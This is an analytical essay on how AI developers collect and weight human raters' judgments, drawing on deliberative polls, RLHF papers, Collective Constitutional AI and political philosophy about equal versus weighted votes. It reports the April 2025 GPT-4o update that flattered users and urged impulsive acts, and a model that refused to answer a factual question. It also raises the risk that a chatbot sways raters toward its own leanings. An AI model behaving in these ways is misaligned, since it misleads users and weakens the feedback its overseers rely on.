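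In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues gave workers one objective task and one subjective one. Discussion could increase accuracy, but it didn't resolve every dispute. Whether people reached agreement depended partly on how much they had disagreed at the start and why. This is useful to a developer because disputes that remain after discussion are more likely to be about values or unclear instructions, which competence weights can't fix.

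Discussion also creates a statistical problem. If one confident person convinces four others, their five answers are no longer independent, and Dawid and Skene's method could overestimate the competence of all five. Researchers can avoid this by recording everyone's answer before and after the discussion and estimating competence only from the first answers.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used an AI mediator in place of the conversation. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political or social question. A language model drafted statements that the group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used the predicted rankings to pick one statement. The members criticized this statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

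Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' opinions also tended to converge. The successful statements included the minority's concerns while respecting the majority's position. The main results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

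The AI mediator was good at finding words that people could accept, but it didn't check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could end up with a clear and popular statement of it. The preference for it over human mediators was modest, at 56% to 44%, though the AI is much cheaper to use with thousands of groups.

### What a change of mind shows

Suppose an American participant supported the secret use of past conversations on Friday and opposed it on Monday. The survey would show the same change whether this person had learned how much a chatbot can infer from old chats, found another member's argument convincing, or wanted to fit in.

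The knowledge quiz provides some evidence of learning. Before the 2023 forum, 34% of Americans could say what hallucinations are, and 50% could afterwards. The share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 20% to 24%. Although the briefing contained all the answers, many people in these "informed" samples still lacked basic facts at the end. A better score also doesn't show that the new facts caused the new opinions. Connecting opinions to what people said is difficult too. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied only the overall changes of opinion at Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, because the transcripts and survey questions did not match cleanly.

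Better designs can separate some of these causes. A 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors surveyed people before they received information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation. Changes between the first two surveys come mostly from the information, and later changes come mostly from the deliberation.

For a factual question, a developer can also check whether discussion brought people closer to the truth. Questions of values have no answer key, and counting how many people changed their minds is a poor substitute, because everyone in a forum might move three points in response to either excellent arguments or a slanted briefing. It would be more convincing if separate groups reached similar conclusions, a different but fair briefing led to the same result, and people still held the opinion months later and could state the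 strongest argument against it.

### Turning discussion into training data

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose people's deliberate judgments as a target for powerful AI systems, but take no firm position on how to combine them. People still disagree after discussion, and most raters will never have taken part in one, so a developer has to decide both how to combine differing judgments and how to treat those made without discussion.

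One option is to train only on the ratings of people who deliberated. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a frank answer about assisted dying with a cautious one, and 40% prefer the frank one. The developer picks 100 of them at random for a weekend of discussion, and afterward 55% of the group prefer the frank answer. If only their ratings count, the frank answer wins. But the margin of error with 100 people is about 10 points either way, so a different 100 might well have chosen the cautious answer.

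If the other 900 raters keep their votes, the frank answer gets only 41.5%. To make it win, each rater who deliberated would have to count more than 18 times as much as each rater who didn't. Even a seemingly generous weight of three would change almost nothing. Whether a small panel may speak for everyone in this way is a democratic question as well as a statistical one. If all 1,000 raters deliberate, the problem disappears because everyone can have the same weight.

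Another option is to predict how the remaining 900 would have changed their minds. The Meta forums suggest that this is risky. On the simple question of whether chatbots should be humanlike, the share in favor rose from 38% to 54% among Spaniards but fell from 42% to 40% among Germans. A model that had learned from the Spanish discussions would have wrongly predicted a rise in German support.

Simulating the discussion with AI doesn't yet solve this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested it on the South Korean reactor poll, using 498 AI agents built from real participants' answers to the first survey. The agents matched neither the panel's initial opinions nor its later changes. Debating each other didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

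Real conversations with a chatbot look more promising. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people talked to a language model about questions from America in One Room and the Meta forums, and about 44% said this had changed their views. Across 65 questions, the average changes tended to resemble those in the original polls. There was no such link among people who had discussed an unrelated topic with the model. But the conversations spread people's opinions out slightly, while the polls had brought them slightly closer together. This may be because people who talk to a chatbot don't have to answer another person who disagrees.

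A developer could offer every rater a conversation with its model before a difficult comparison, rather than guess what the rater would think after one. However, the model would then influence the feedback that trains its successor. If the model leans towards cautious answers about assisted dying, it could persuade raters to reward more caution.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. This saves the person time, but only the agent is exposed to the arguments. If the agent's position changes during the discussion, the change can't be attributed to the person until they have approved it.

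The remaining option is to turn a forum's conclusions into written principles. Tessler and colleagues' mediator produces statements that could serve as such principles. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,000 people draft a constitution for AI. Raters or a language model can then judge answers by the principles, as the AI judge did in Sana and colleagues' experiment.

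Principles help with the mismatch between polls and training data because a single principle can apply to thousands of pairs of answers. The 1,545 participants in the 2023 forum gave about 55,600 ratings in the second survey, counting the 36 proposals in the control comparison. That is close to the 57,750 comparisons that Sana and colleagues took from PRISM, but the forum's ratings cover only 36 questions, while training needs judgments on thousands of different prompts. At 38 proposals per weekend, discussing each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs of answers would take 275 weekends, or more than five years.

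A principle also leaves out detail and the size of the majority behind it. Suppose the forum's conclusion becomes "Don't use past conversations unless the user knows about it", and a chatbot begins a reply by mentioning the user's divorce, which came up a month ago. The principle rules this out if the user doesn't know that the chatbot remembers, but otherwise it doesn't help a rater decide whether mentioning the divorce is thoughtful or tactless. Two conclusions also look equally firm when written as rules, even if one had much more support. After the discussions, 52% of Americans wanted chatbots to be as humanlike as possible if users know what they are, while 78% wanted chatbots to use past conversations if users know about it and can delete them.

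Developers could reserve discussion for the most contested comparisons. Before a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024, the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan collected opinions online and chose the five statements that divided people most. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that only 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's impact on industry, and describes this as a sign of more entrenched positions. A developer could similarly find the few dozen kinds of prompt on which raters disagree most, have a representative sample discuss examples of each, and ask ordinary raters to apply the resulting principles to the rest. The people who took part in the discussions could then compare answers from the finished model and say whether it behaves as they intended.

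## What AI developers have done with raters' judgments

For their 2022 papers on training assistants, OpenAI and Anthropic both decided whom to hire, whose work to keep and which comparisons to discard, so some people's judgments were given no weight. Neither company weighted anyone's judgments by a score for expertise.

### Choosing raters in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT and chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening test, in which applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers had labeled the same material and looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings, but they made the final choice subjectively.

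A cutoff like this can remove people for their tastes. Suppose the researchers prefer blunt feedback on short stories, and an applicant spots factual errors 95% of the time but picks the gentler answer on 95% of the questions about tone. If a fifth of the test is about tone, she agrees with the researchers on 77% of it and passes. If a quarter is about tone, she agrees on 72.5% and fails.

The screening test may not have changed the ratings much. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often. This doesn't show that the public would agree with them, since people who take this kind of work may be alike in other ways. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under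 35 and nobody was 65 or older.

OpenAI generally told raters to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, so raters could give themselves zero weight on those items. While collecting the training data, it told them to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed those priorities for the final evaluation. Because an instruction like that applies to every rater, it may well affect the model more than hiring or rejecting any one of them.

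Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one person each, which saved money but hid disagreement. They recognized that average preferences might be the wrong target. They suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group, which would weight raters by how much they have at stake.

Anthropic screened raters on their writing rather than on agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how its researchers started with the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. This screening can keep a good writer with unusual tastes, but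 it could also exclude someone with sound judgment and poor English.

When the researchers later checked about 320 examples, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Even fairly accurate people can agree this rarely. If every comparison had a right answer and two people each found it 75% of the time, they would agree on 62.5% of comparisons, provided their errors were independent. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' clicks, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, perhaps because training averaged out some random errors.

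Averaging couldn't remove the workers' shared mistakes, such as often preferring answers with web links that didn't work.

Anthropic also asked workers how strongly they preferred one answer over another, but it just dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and counted the rest equally.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A developer also has to decide how much weight to give raters' judgments relative to other kinds of feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weights of these signals shape the model, but doesn't publish them.

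OpenAI's expert testers are experienced model designers who have "internalized the Model Spec" and who talk to each new model before its release. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many there are, what it pays them or how it selects them. They are partly experts in what the company wants, so in Coyne's terms they extend the designers' judgment.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

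The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. With the same ratings, raising the thumbs signal's weight to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points.

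Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in that round of testing, and the company had no test for it that could block a launch. OpenAI went with the users' response over the expert testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

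OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A few days later, it promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even if users in a trial like the model. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add tests for sycophancy. Blocking a launch over such problems goes further than weighting feedback, because one good objection can override any number of thumbs-up ratings. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers would have to object, or how confident they would have to be.

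The episode is a good reason to be careful with quick approval from many people. Someone who gets enthusiastic praise for a bad business plan can click thumbs-up long before the business fails. The user knows if the reply was pleasant but may be wrong about whether the advice was sound. Giving that click less weight when judging the advice corrects for a possible factual error. This approach fits with Chi and colleagues' finding that lay raters often missed endorsement that both experts had noticed.

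It is less clear how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

One failure is also not enough to determine how much weight the expert testers' judgments should get. The testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify it, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, too few to estimate a tester's accuracy. How warm a chatbot should be is also partly a question of taste, and model designers have no special knowledge of what users ought to want.

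### Collective Constitutional AI

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users of the product who choose to click. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project instead asked a sample of 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. However, the researchers excluded anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because such people had given poor data in a pilot.

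Participants used Polis, a website on which people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered offensive or out of scope, which left 275 statements. Unlike participants in Meta's forums, these people didn't talk to each other or question experts, so they voted and wrote statements without deliberating.

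The votes didn't all have the same effect. The researchers used voting patterns to sort people into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 98% of A and 60% of B support a statement, 90% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would get in, even though fewer participants support it. When both groups support a statement at the same rate, one extra supporter in B raises its score four times as much as one in A.

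Huang, Siddarth and colleagues chose this method to protect minorities from the majority. It gives a small group power, but only if its members are sorted into a group of their own. Someone whose views are rare within both groups isn't protected.

The researchers kept 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution for its Claude models. They merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't count more just because many people had submitted it, and the public's constitution ended up with 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). They decided against using the best-supported principles more often in training. About half of the concepts matched those in Anthropic's constitution, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities.

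Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, turns such principles into feedback. A language model reads an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks between two answers, as a rater would. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human comparisons used to teach helpfulness.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
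|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. The raters were Americans who earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. The gap in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gap in the last row is barely statistically significant, and it corresponds to the higher-rated model winning only 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this rating harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

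The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age, religion and disability. It was also more likely to give factual answers to controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Surprisingly, the model's answers to opinion polls were slightly less like those of Americans. Its similarity score was two or three percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who asked for impartiality probably wanted that, so a developer who judged the model by how well it mimics public opinion would have penalized it for following the public's instructions.

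The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It doesn't show whether this voting rule works better than simple majority support, because the researchers didn't train a model on the statements that majority support would have selected. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

### Public input at OpenAI

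OpenAI started by funding ten outside teams, including the one behind Inclusive.AI. In *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), it reported that public opinion sometimes changed from one day to the next. One team found that in every session, a few people felt strongly that assistants shouldn't refuse certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. OpenAI then set up its own team to collect public input.

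In that team's main survey, published in August 2025 as *Collective alignment*, about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers to sensitive prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and said what a good answer should do.

The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

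OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. In the other, an AI model suggested changes and tested which would bring the AI ranking closer to the participants' rankings. If that test counted every ranking equally, someone who reviewed 20 prompts would have had four times as much influence as someone who reviewed five.

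OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Changes to the most basic rules were the least likely to be adopted. One adopted change revised the wording on political content, according to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. The summary site LLMBase lists erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences as the two main areas in which OpenAI didn't adopt what participants wanted.

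OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings, because people who judge one conversation at a time may not think about what happens when a chatbot writes targeted political messages for millions of users, or about children who might see erotica. But this is a reason to tell participants about those risks and ask them again. The company acknowledges that it needs methods that allow more time for deliberation. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and participants neither voted on the changes nor discussed them with each other. The company used their rankings as evidence but was not bound by them.

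OpenAI's follow-up gives people an explicit way to express intensity. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used ratings from the same group of participants, who had scored possible criteria for each answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own. If an answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds this amount to its score:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

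Suppose the ten people from the earlier example rate the criterion "soften any criticism". The seven who like blunt feedback mildly dislike it and rate it −3. The three who like gentle feedback rate it +8. The average is +0.3, so the minority wins because its members care more. If the seven exaggerate and rate it −10, the average falls to −4.6. Participants have no fixed budget of points to limit such exaggeration, and the formula doesn't rescale each person's ratings.

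The fourth root also favors people who write their own criteria. A criterion that 16 people rate 8 on average contributes 16 points, while one that a single person writes and rates 8 contributes 8 points. Other participants never see the criterion that person wrote, so they can't vote against it.

A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt and weights them equally. This removes most of the formula's strange effects, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

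Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on 140 prompts with 982 people, of whom 297 were new to the project. A person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered about 75% of the pairs the same way as everyone's combined rankings. The two versions did almost equally well. Neither version ignored how strongly people felt, so the test doesn't show whether including intensity helped. The researchers present the scores as a way to compare and understand models, and caution that a higher score isn't always better.

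Anthropic has also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it describes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. The company hopes these "might inform" Claude's constitution, but doesn't commit to following anyone's advice. One conversation led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments, and Claude then misbehaved much less often in several internal tests. An idea like this doesn't need a weight, because the company can test whether it works.

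Anthropic (2026) has also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, about 50 times as many people as took part in Collective Constitutional AI. The published results cover their hopes and fears, such as the fear, shared by nearly two thirds, that AI would lead to job losses. These results may help a company set priorities, but they don't determine which of two answers a model should give.

### When an AI model does the rating

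If an AI model makes most of the comparisons, weighting individual raters has less direct effect. Suppose a training set has 9,000 comparisons from an AI judge and 1,000 from people, including 100 from pharmacists. Counting each pharmacist's comparisons three times raises the pharmacists' share from 1% to 2.9%. Changing a few words in the principle the judge applies could alter thousands of its choices.

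The AI judge resembles a single rater who supplied 90% of the data. The same misunderstanding can affect all 9,000 of its comparisons, so they aren't independent opinions. Choosing the judge is therefore an important weighting decision, even if nobody calls it one.

Human raters also influence the judge. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained its Model Spec ranker on human preference data, which probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. Some of the ranker's 80% agreement with the participants may therefore come from earlier raters rather than from the Model Spec. A rule such as "be respectful" is open to interpretation, and a judge that learned about respect from 40 contractors may apply their idea of it to everyone.

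Developers can also use raters' judgments to decide which written criteria to keep. In *OpenRubrics* (2026), a model compares preferred and rejected answers and writes criteria that explain the difference. The researchers then discard criteria that are inconsistent with the recorded preference. Their reward model beat strong models of the same size by 8.4%.

This check is useful when the recorded preference is correct. But if a developer records only the majority's choice on the short stories, the criterion "softens criticism" would be discarded as noise, and an AI judge would apply the majority's taste to every new story. The developer would apply the weights on the original raters only once, when recording the preference, but they would affect every comparison the judge made afterward.

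A developer can test for this by having people from different groups judge a sample of the pairs the AI judged, then reporting the AI's agreement with each group separately.

Tracing a model's behavior back to anyone's vote becomes harder as its constitution leaves more to the model's judgment. In January 2026, Anthropic moved from a simple list of principles towards a document that teaches Claude how to think, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic alone decides the constitution's content, and that such a thorough document can make open political questions look settled. Weighting raters differently wouldn't answer that objection, because raters don't approve the document.

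## The democratic case for equal weight, and the replies

A company that chooses its raters and decides how much to rely on them also decides whose opinions shape its model. Democrats would object that everyone should have the same say. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends political equality with an argument that Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, describe roughly as follows:

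1. Some decisions are shared, so people can't each have the result they want.
2. Everyone's interests in these decisions deserve equal consideration.
3. So everyone should have equal power over them.

If a company releases a single chatbot, its tone is a shared decision in this sense. Each of the ten raters who judged feedback on short stories would get a tenth of the power over that tone, whether they prefer blunt or gentle feedback.

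Equality alone doesn't justify voting, however. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, points out that a coin flip also gives everyone an equal chance to change the result, because nobody has any. A developer who settled every comparison by coin flip would treat all ten raters equally but ignore their judgments. We ask for people's judgments because we expect them to be better than chance. But if the quality of judgments matters, defenders of equal weight have to explain why better judges shouldn't have more votes.

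### Mill's extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill (1861), in *Considerations on Representative Government*, thought that almost everyone should have a vote and that educated people should have more than one. His argument was roughly this:

1. When people share an interest in a decision and disagree about it, someone has to give way.
2. A wiser person's opinion is worth more than a less wise person's.
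3. We can't reliably tell which of two individuals is wiser, but education and occupation are a fair guide for large groups.
4. So people in the better-educated groups should have extra votes.

Mill suggested giving extra votes to university graduates, members of the professions and people who had done skilled or managerial work for about three years. He opposed basing extra votes on property, except as a temporary measure, because wealth depends more on luck than on merit. He also wanted anyone, however poor, to be able to earn them by passing an examination. He didn't think a smaller say was insulting, but wrote that "every one has a right to feel insulted by being made a nobody". By that standard, a developer should give less weight to raters who do badly on an entry test instead of turning them away.

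Mill also insisted that the people with extra votes must not be able to outvote everyone else. If experts are a share g of the raters, each expert can have at most (1 − g) / g votes. Experts who make up 10% of a pool could have nine votes each. In MultiPref, two of the four people judging each pair have graduate degrees, so the limit is one vote and a developer couldn't give the graduates extra weight. The pharmacist who judges a drug dose alongside two laypeople could have two votes but not three.

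Respecting this limit can reduce accuracy only slightly. The earlier group of one expert and four laypeople is right 90% of the time when the expert decides alone and 78.6% of the time under equal votes. With three votes for the expert, which Mill's limit allows, the group is right 89% of the time, because the laypeople overrule the expert only when all four disagree with the expert.

Mill also supported plural voting because he thought equal votes teach citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. This hardly applies to raters, who seldom learn how much weight their ratings have. But Mill required that ordinary people be able to understand and accept the reasons for any extra votes, and a developer who keeps the weights secret does not meet that requirement.

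### Why knowing more may not justify ruling

Estlund agrees with Mill that some people know more about politics than others, and that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely. But he rejects the inference that people who know more should therefore have more power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund makes the same point about economists and laws in *expertboss fallacy*, a short post on Cato Unbound (2006).

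Most citizens never consented to majority rule either, so Estlund needs something more to favor democracy. He adds a requirement about justification:

1. Nobody may have authority over others unless every reasonable point of view could accept the justification for it.
2. Reasonable people can doubt any claim that a particular group is wiser about politics.
3. So no group may have extra power on the grounds that it is wiser.

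Estlund counts some mistaken objections as "reasonable". He would ignore objections from Nazis, but not from an atheist who doubts that the pope knows which laws are best, even if the pope does know. He doesn't say exactly which objections qualify.

Estlund argues that equal voting doesn't have to pass the same test, because unequal voting involves some people ruling others in a way that equal voting doesn't. This argument is less convincing for people who always lose. Coyne notes that a minority has more reason to accept majority rule when it can expect to win on other questions. If the three raters who like gentle feedback are also in the minority on humor, politics and religion, equal votes may never get them anything they want.

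Mill could reply that nobody reasonable denies the value of education. Estlund accepts this but raises what he calls the demographic objection, that educated people may also differ from others in ways that make their judgment worse. Graduates might know more about immigration, for example, but also be more prejudiced or have less experience of competing for low-paid work.

Even if a developer chose graduates who match the population in race, class and gender, a critic might suspect that they are unusually prejudiced in a way no survey can detect, or have some other bias nobody has thought of. Estlund considers such suspicions reasonable given the history of schemes that gave some citizens more power than others. The suspicions defeat the proposal even if they are false, because a reasonable doubt is enough to show that not everyone could accept it.

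That is a very demanding standard, since more evidence may never remove the doubt. It also works against some proposals that egalitarians might like. Estlund tentatively applies it to claims that rural voters or victims of injustice have special insight. OpenAI researchers suggested in 2022 that raters from a minority group could count more when a text particularly affects that group. On Estlund's view, a developer couldn't justify this by saying these raters understand the issue better, but could still argue that they have more to lose.

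Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalize the worry about hidden bias, arguing that choosing voters by observed competence will often produce a biased group. The effect on accuracy can be large if the people who pass a test make the same mistakes. If they are each right 90% of the time but always err together, their majority is also right only 90% of the time. The majority in a group of 21 less able people, each right 70% of the time and with independent errors, is right 97% of the time.

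### Brennan's case against incompetent voters

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks Estlund has made the case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, look harder than it is. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, doesn't claim that experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people shouldn't be:

1. It is unjust to force a high-stakes decision on people if those who made it were incompetent or morally unreasonable.
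2. Elections force high-stakes decisions on people, and many voters are incompetent.
3. So it is unjust to let everyone vote.

Brennan compares voters to a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant. The defendant has a right to object even if the verdict happens to be correct, and even if the same jury handled its other cases well.

Brennan would require people to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates before voting. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that this would be unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about what belongs on the exam. But he thinks it would be no worse than a minimum voting age, which excludes some capable 17-year-olds and admits some incapable adults. He thinks universal suffrage is a greater injustice, about as bad as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

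That comparison depends on how incompetent voters really are and how well the exam would work. Brennan acknowledges that a ruling party might use the exam to exclude its opponents, and that nobody knows whether it would produce better results. He suggests trying the exam in one American state first.

An entry test for raters carries a similar risk, because the developer writes it. For example, OpenAI's test for InstructGPT raters measured their agreement with its researchers. A political party that tested voters on whether they agreed with it would not be measuring their competence.

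Brennan's argument is also weaker for chatbots because companies don't force anyone to follow a chatbot's answers. It still partly applies when an answer could hurt someone. In another of his examples, a physician chooses a drug by asking a witchdoctor to read the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup. This would be wrong even if the patient were free to refuse the drug. A developer who trained a model's medical answers on the guesses of people who know nothing about medicine would put users at a similar risk.

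Brennan gives a separate reply to the demographic objection in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (200 Proof Liberals, 2020). He points out that real electorates are already unrepresentative, because richer and more advantaged people vote more often. He thinks enlightened preference voting would do better. Under this method, everyone votes, and the government estimates what the same population would choose if it were fully informed.

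A developer could try this with raters. Suppose half the raters in a pool are older and half are younger, and the older ones are more likely to be informed about the subject.

| Raters | Share of the pool | Prefer answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Older, informed | 30% | 70% |
| Older, uninformed | 20% | 50% |
| Younger, informed | 10% | 40% |
| Younger, uninformed | 40% | 20% |

If everyone counts equally, A gets 43% and loses. If only the informed raters count, A gets 62.5%, but three quarters of those raters are older. The enlightened estimate gives each age group half the weight and assumes that everyone would vote like the informed people of their age. A then gets 55%. So about 12 points of A's gain are associated with knowledge, and the rest comes from older people being overrepresented among the informed raters.

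This removes only the bias that the developer measured. Younger people who are informed about a subject may also be richer than their peers, or have looked into it because they already favored A. If so, an uninformed person who learned the same facts might not agree with them.

Brennan also ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to advantaged people. Enlightened preference voting comes first and ordinary democracy is in the middle. Plural voting and restricted suffrage come last, so the exam does worse than democracy by his own ranking.

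### When the question is a drug dose

Most of Estlund's objections have little force when the question is whether a model has given the correct dose of a drug. A developer who counts a pharmacist's judgment three times is using it as evidence about a fact, which gives the pharmacist no authority over anyone. Reasonable people can also agree that pharmacists know more about doses than most people do.

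Pharmacists could still have hidden biases, such as a mistake they all learned from the same textbook. A developer can catch these with anchor questions whose answers come from careful studies, but no such questions exist to test whether graduates have better values than other people.

*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only if it remedies other people's unreliability, and only if following the expert doesn't create much the same problem again. People who can't calculate a dose can still recognize a licensed pharmacist, but people with poor political judgment would have to rely on that judgment to pick a political expert.

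In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends giving power to expert institutions in non-political fields that become relevant to politics. This would support letting pharmacists decide what the dose of a drug should be, but not letting them decide whether a chatbot should reveal a dangerous dose.

For questions like that, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should influence the decision by giving reasons that others can accept or reject. The pharmacist could explain how easily someone might take a fatal overdose, and every rater could then cast one vote on whether to disclose the figure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept extra votes for better-informed people only when everyone has the same interests.

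Brighouse and Fleurbaey also consider whether people with better moral judgment should have more power. They propose a minimum standard, with equal power for everyone above it, because officially ranking people's moral abilities would hurt those at the bottom. A developer could similarly remove raters who click at random and count all the others equally on questions of value, provided that the test for random clicking doesn't also exclude raters for having unusual values.

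### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme but don't think all unequal votes are unfair. They argue that equal power makes sense only when people have about the same amount at stake:

1. Shared institutions should give equal consideration to everyone's interests.
2. When a decision affects some people much more than others, equal votes allow people with little to lose to overrule people with a lot to lose.
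3. So each person's power should be in proportion to their stake.

Proponents of weighting by stakes point out that people with more at stake in a decision often already have more say in it. People decide for themselves where to live because nobody else has as much at stake, and towns make many of their own decisions for the same reason. On this view, equal votes in a national election are fair because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result.

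Suppose five people compare two answers about the ingredients of a dish. One answer is short, while the other is tediously complete and mentions that the dish may contain traces of nuts. Four people slightly prefer the short answer, with a stake of 1 each. The fifth has a severe nut allergy and prefers the complete answer, with a stake of 50. The short answer wins four to one if everyone counts equally, but the complete answer wins 50 to four if votes are weighted by stake.

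Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about such votes. Let I(x) be how well off a person is with answer x. When people choose between x and y, each person's vote gets the weight

weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|,

where f is a function that rises more slowly as people become better off. If everyone votes for the answer that is best for them, the winner is the answer with the higher total of f(I). This is because the weights on one side add up to what those people would gain from x, and the weights on the other side add up to what the rest would lose.

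The function f lets the developer give priority to people who are badly off. If f is the square root, a gain from 1 to 4 gets a weight of 1, while a gain from 100 to 103 gets a weight of about 0.15, although both are gains of three points.

A vote can still be useful when a developer knows everyone's stakes, because stakes are only how much an answer matters to each person, and the developer may not know which answer is better for them. For example, a developer may know that a description of an image matters most to blind users without knowing which description they would find more useful.

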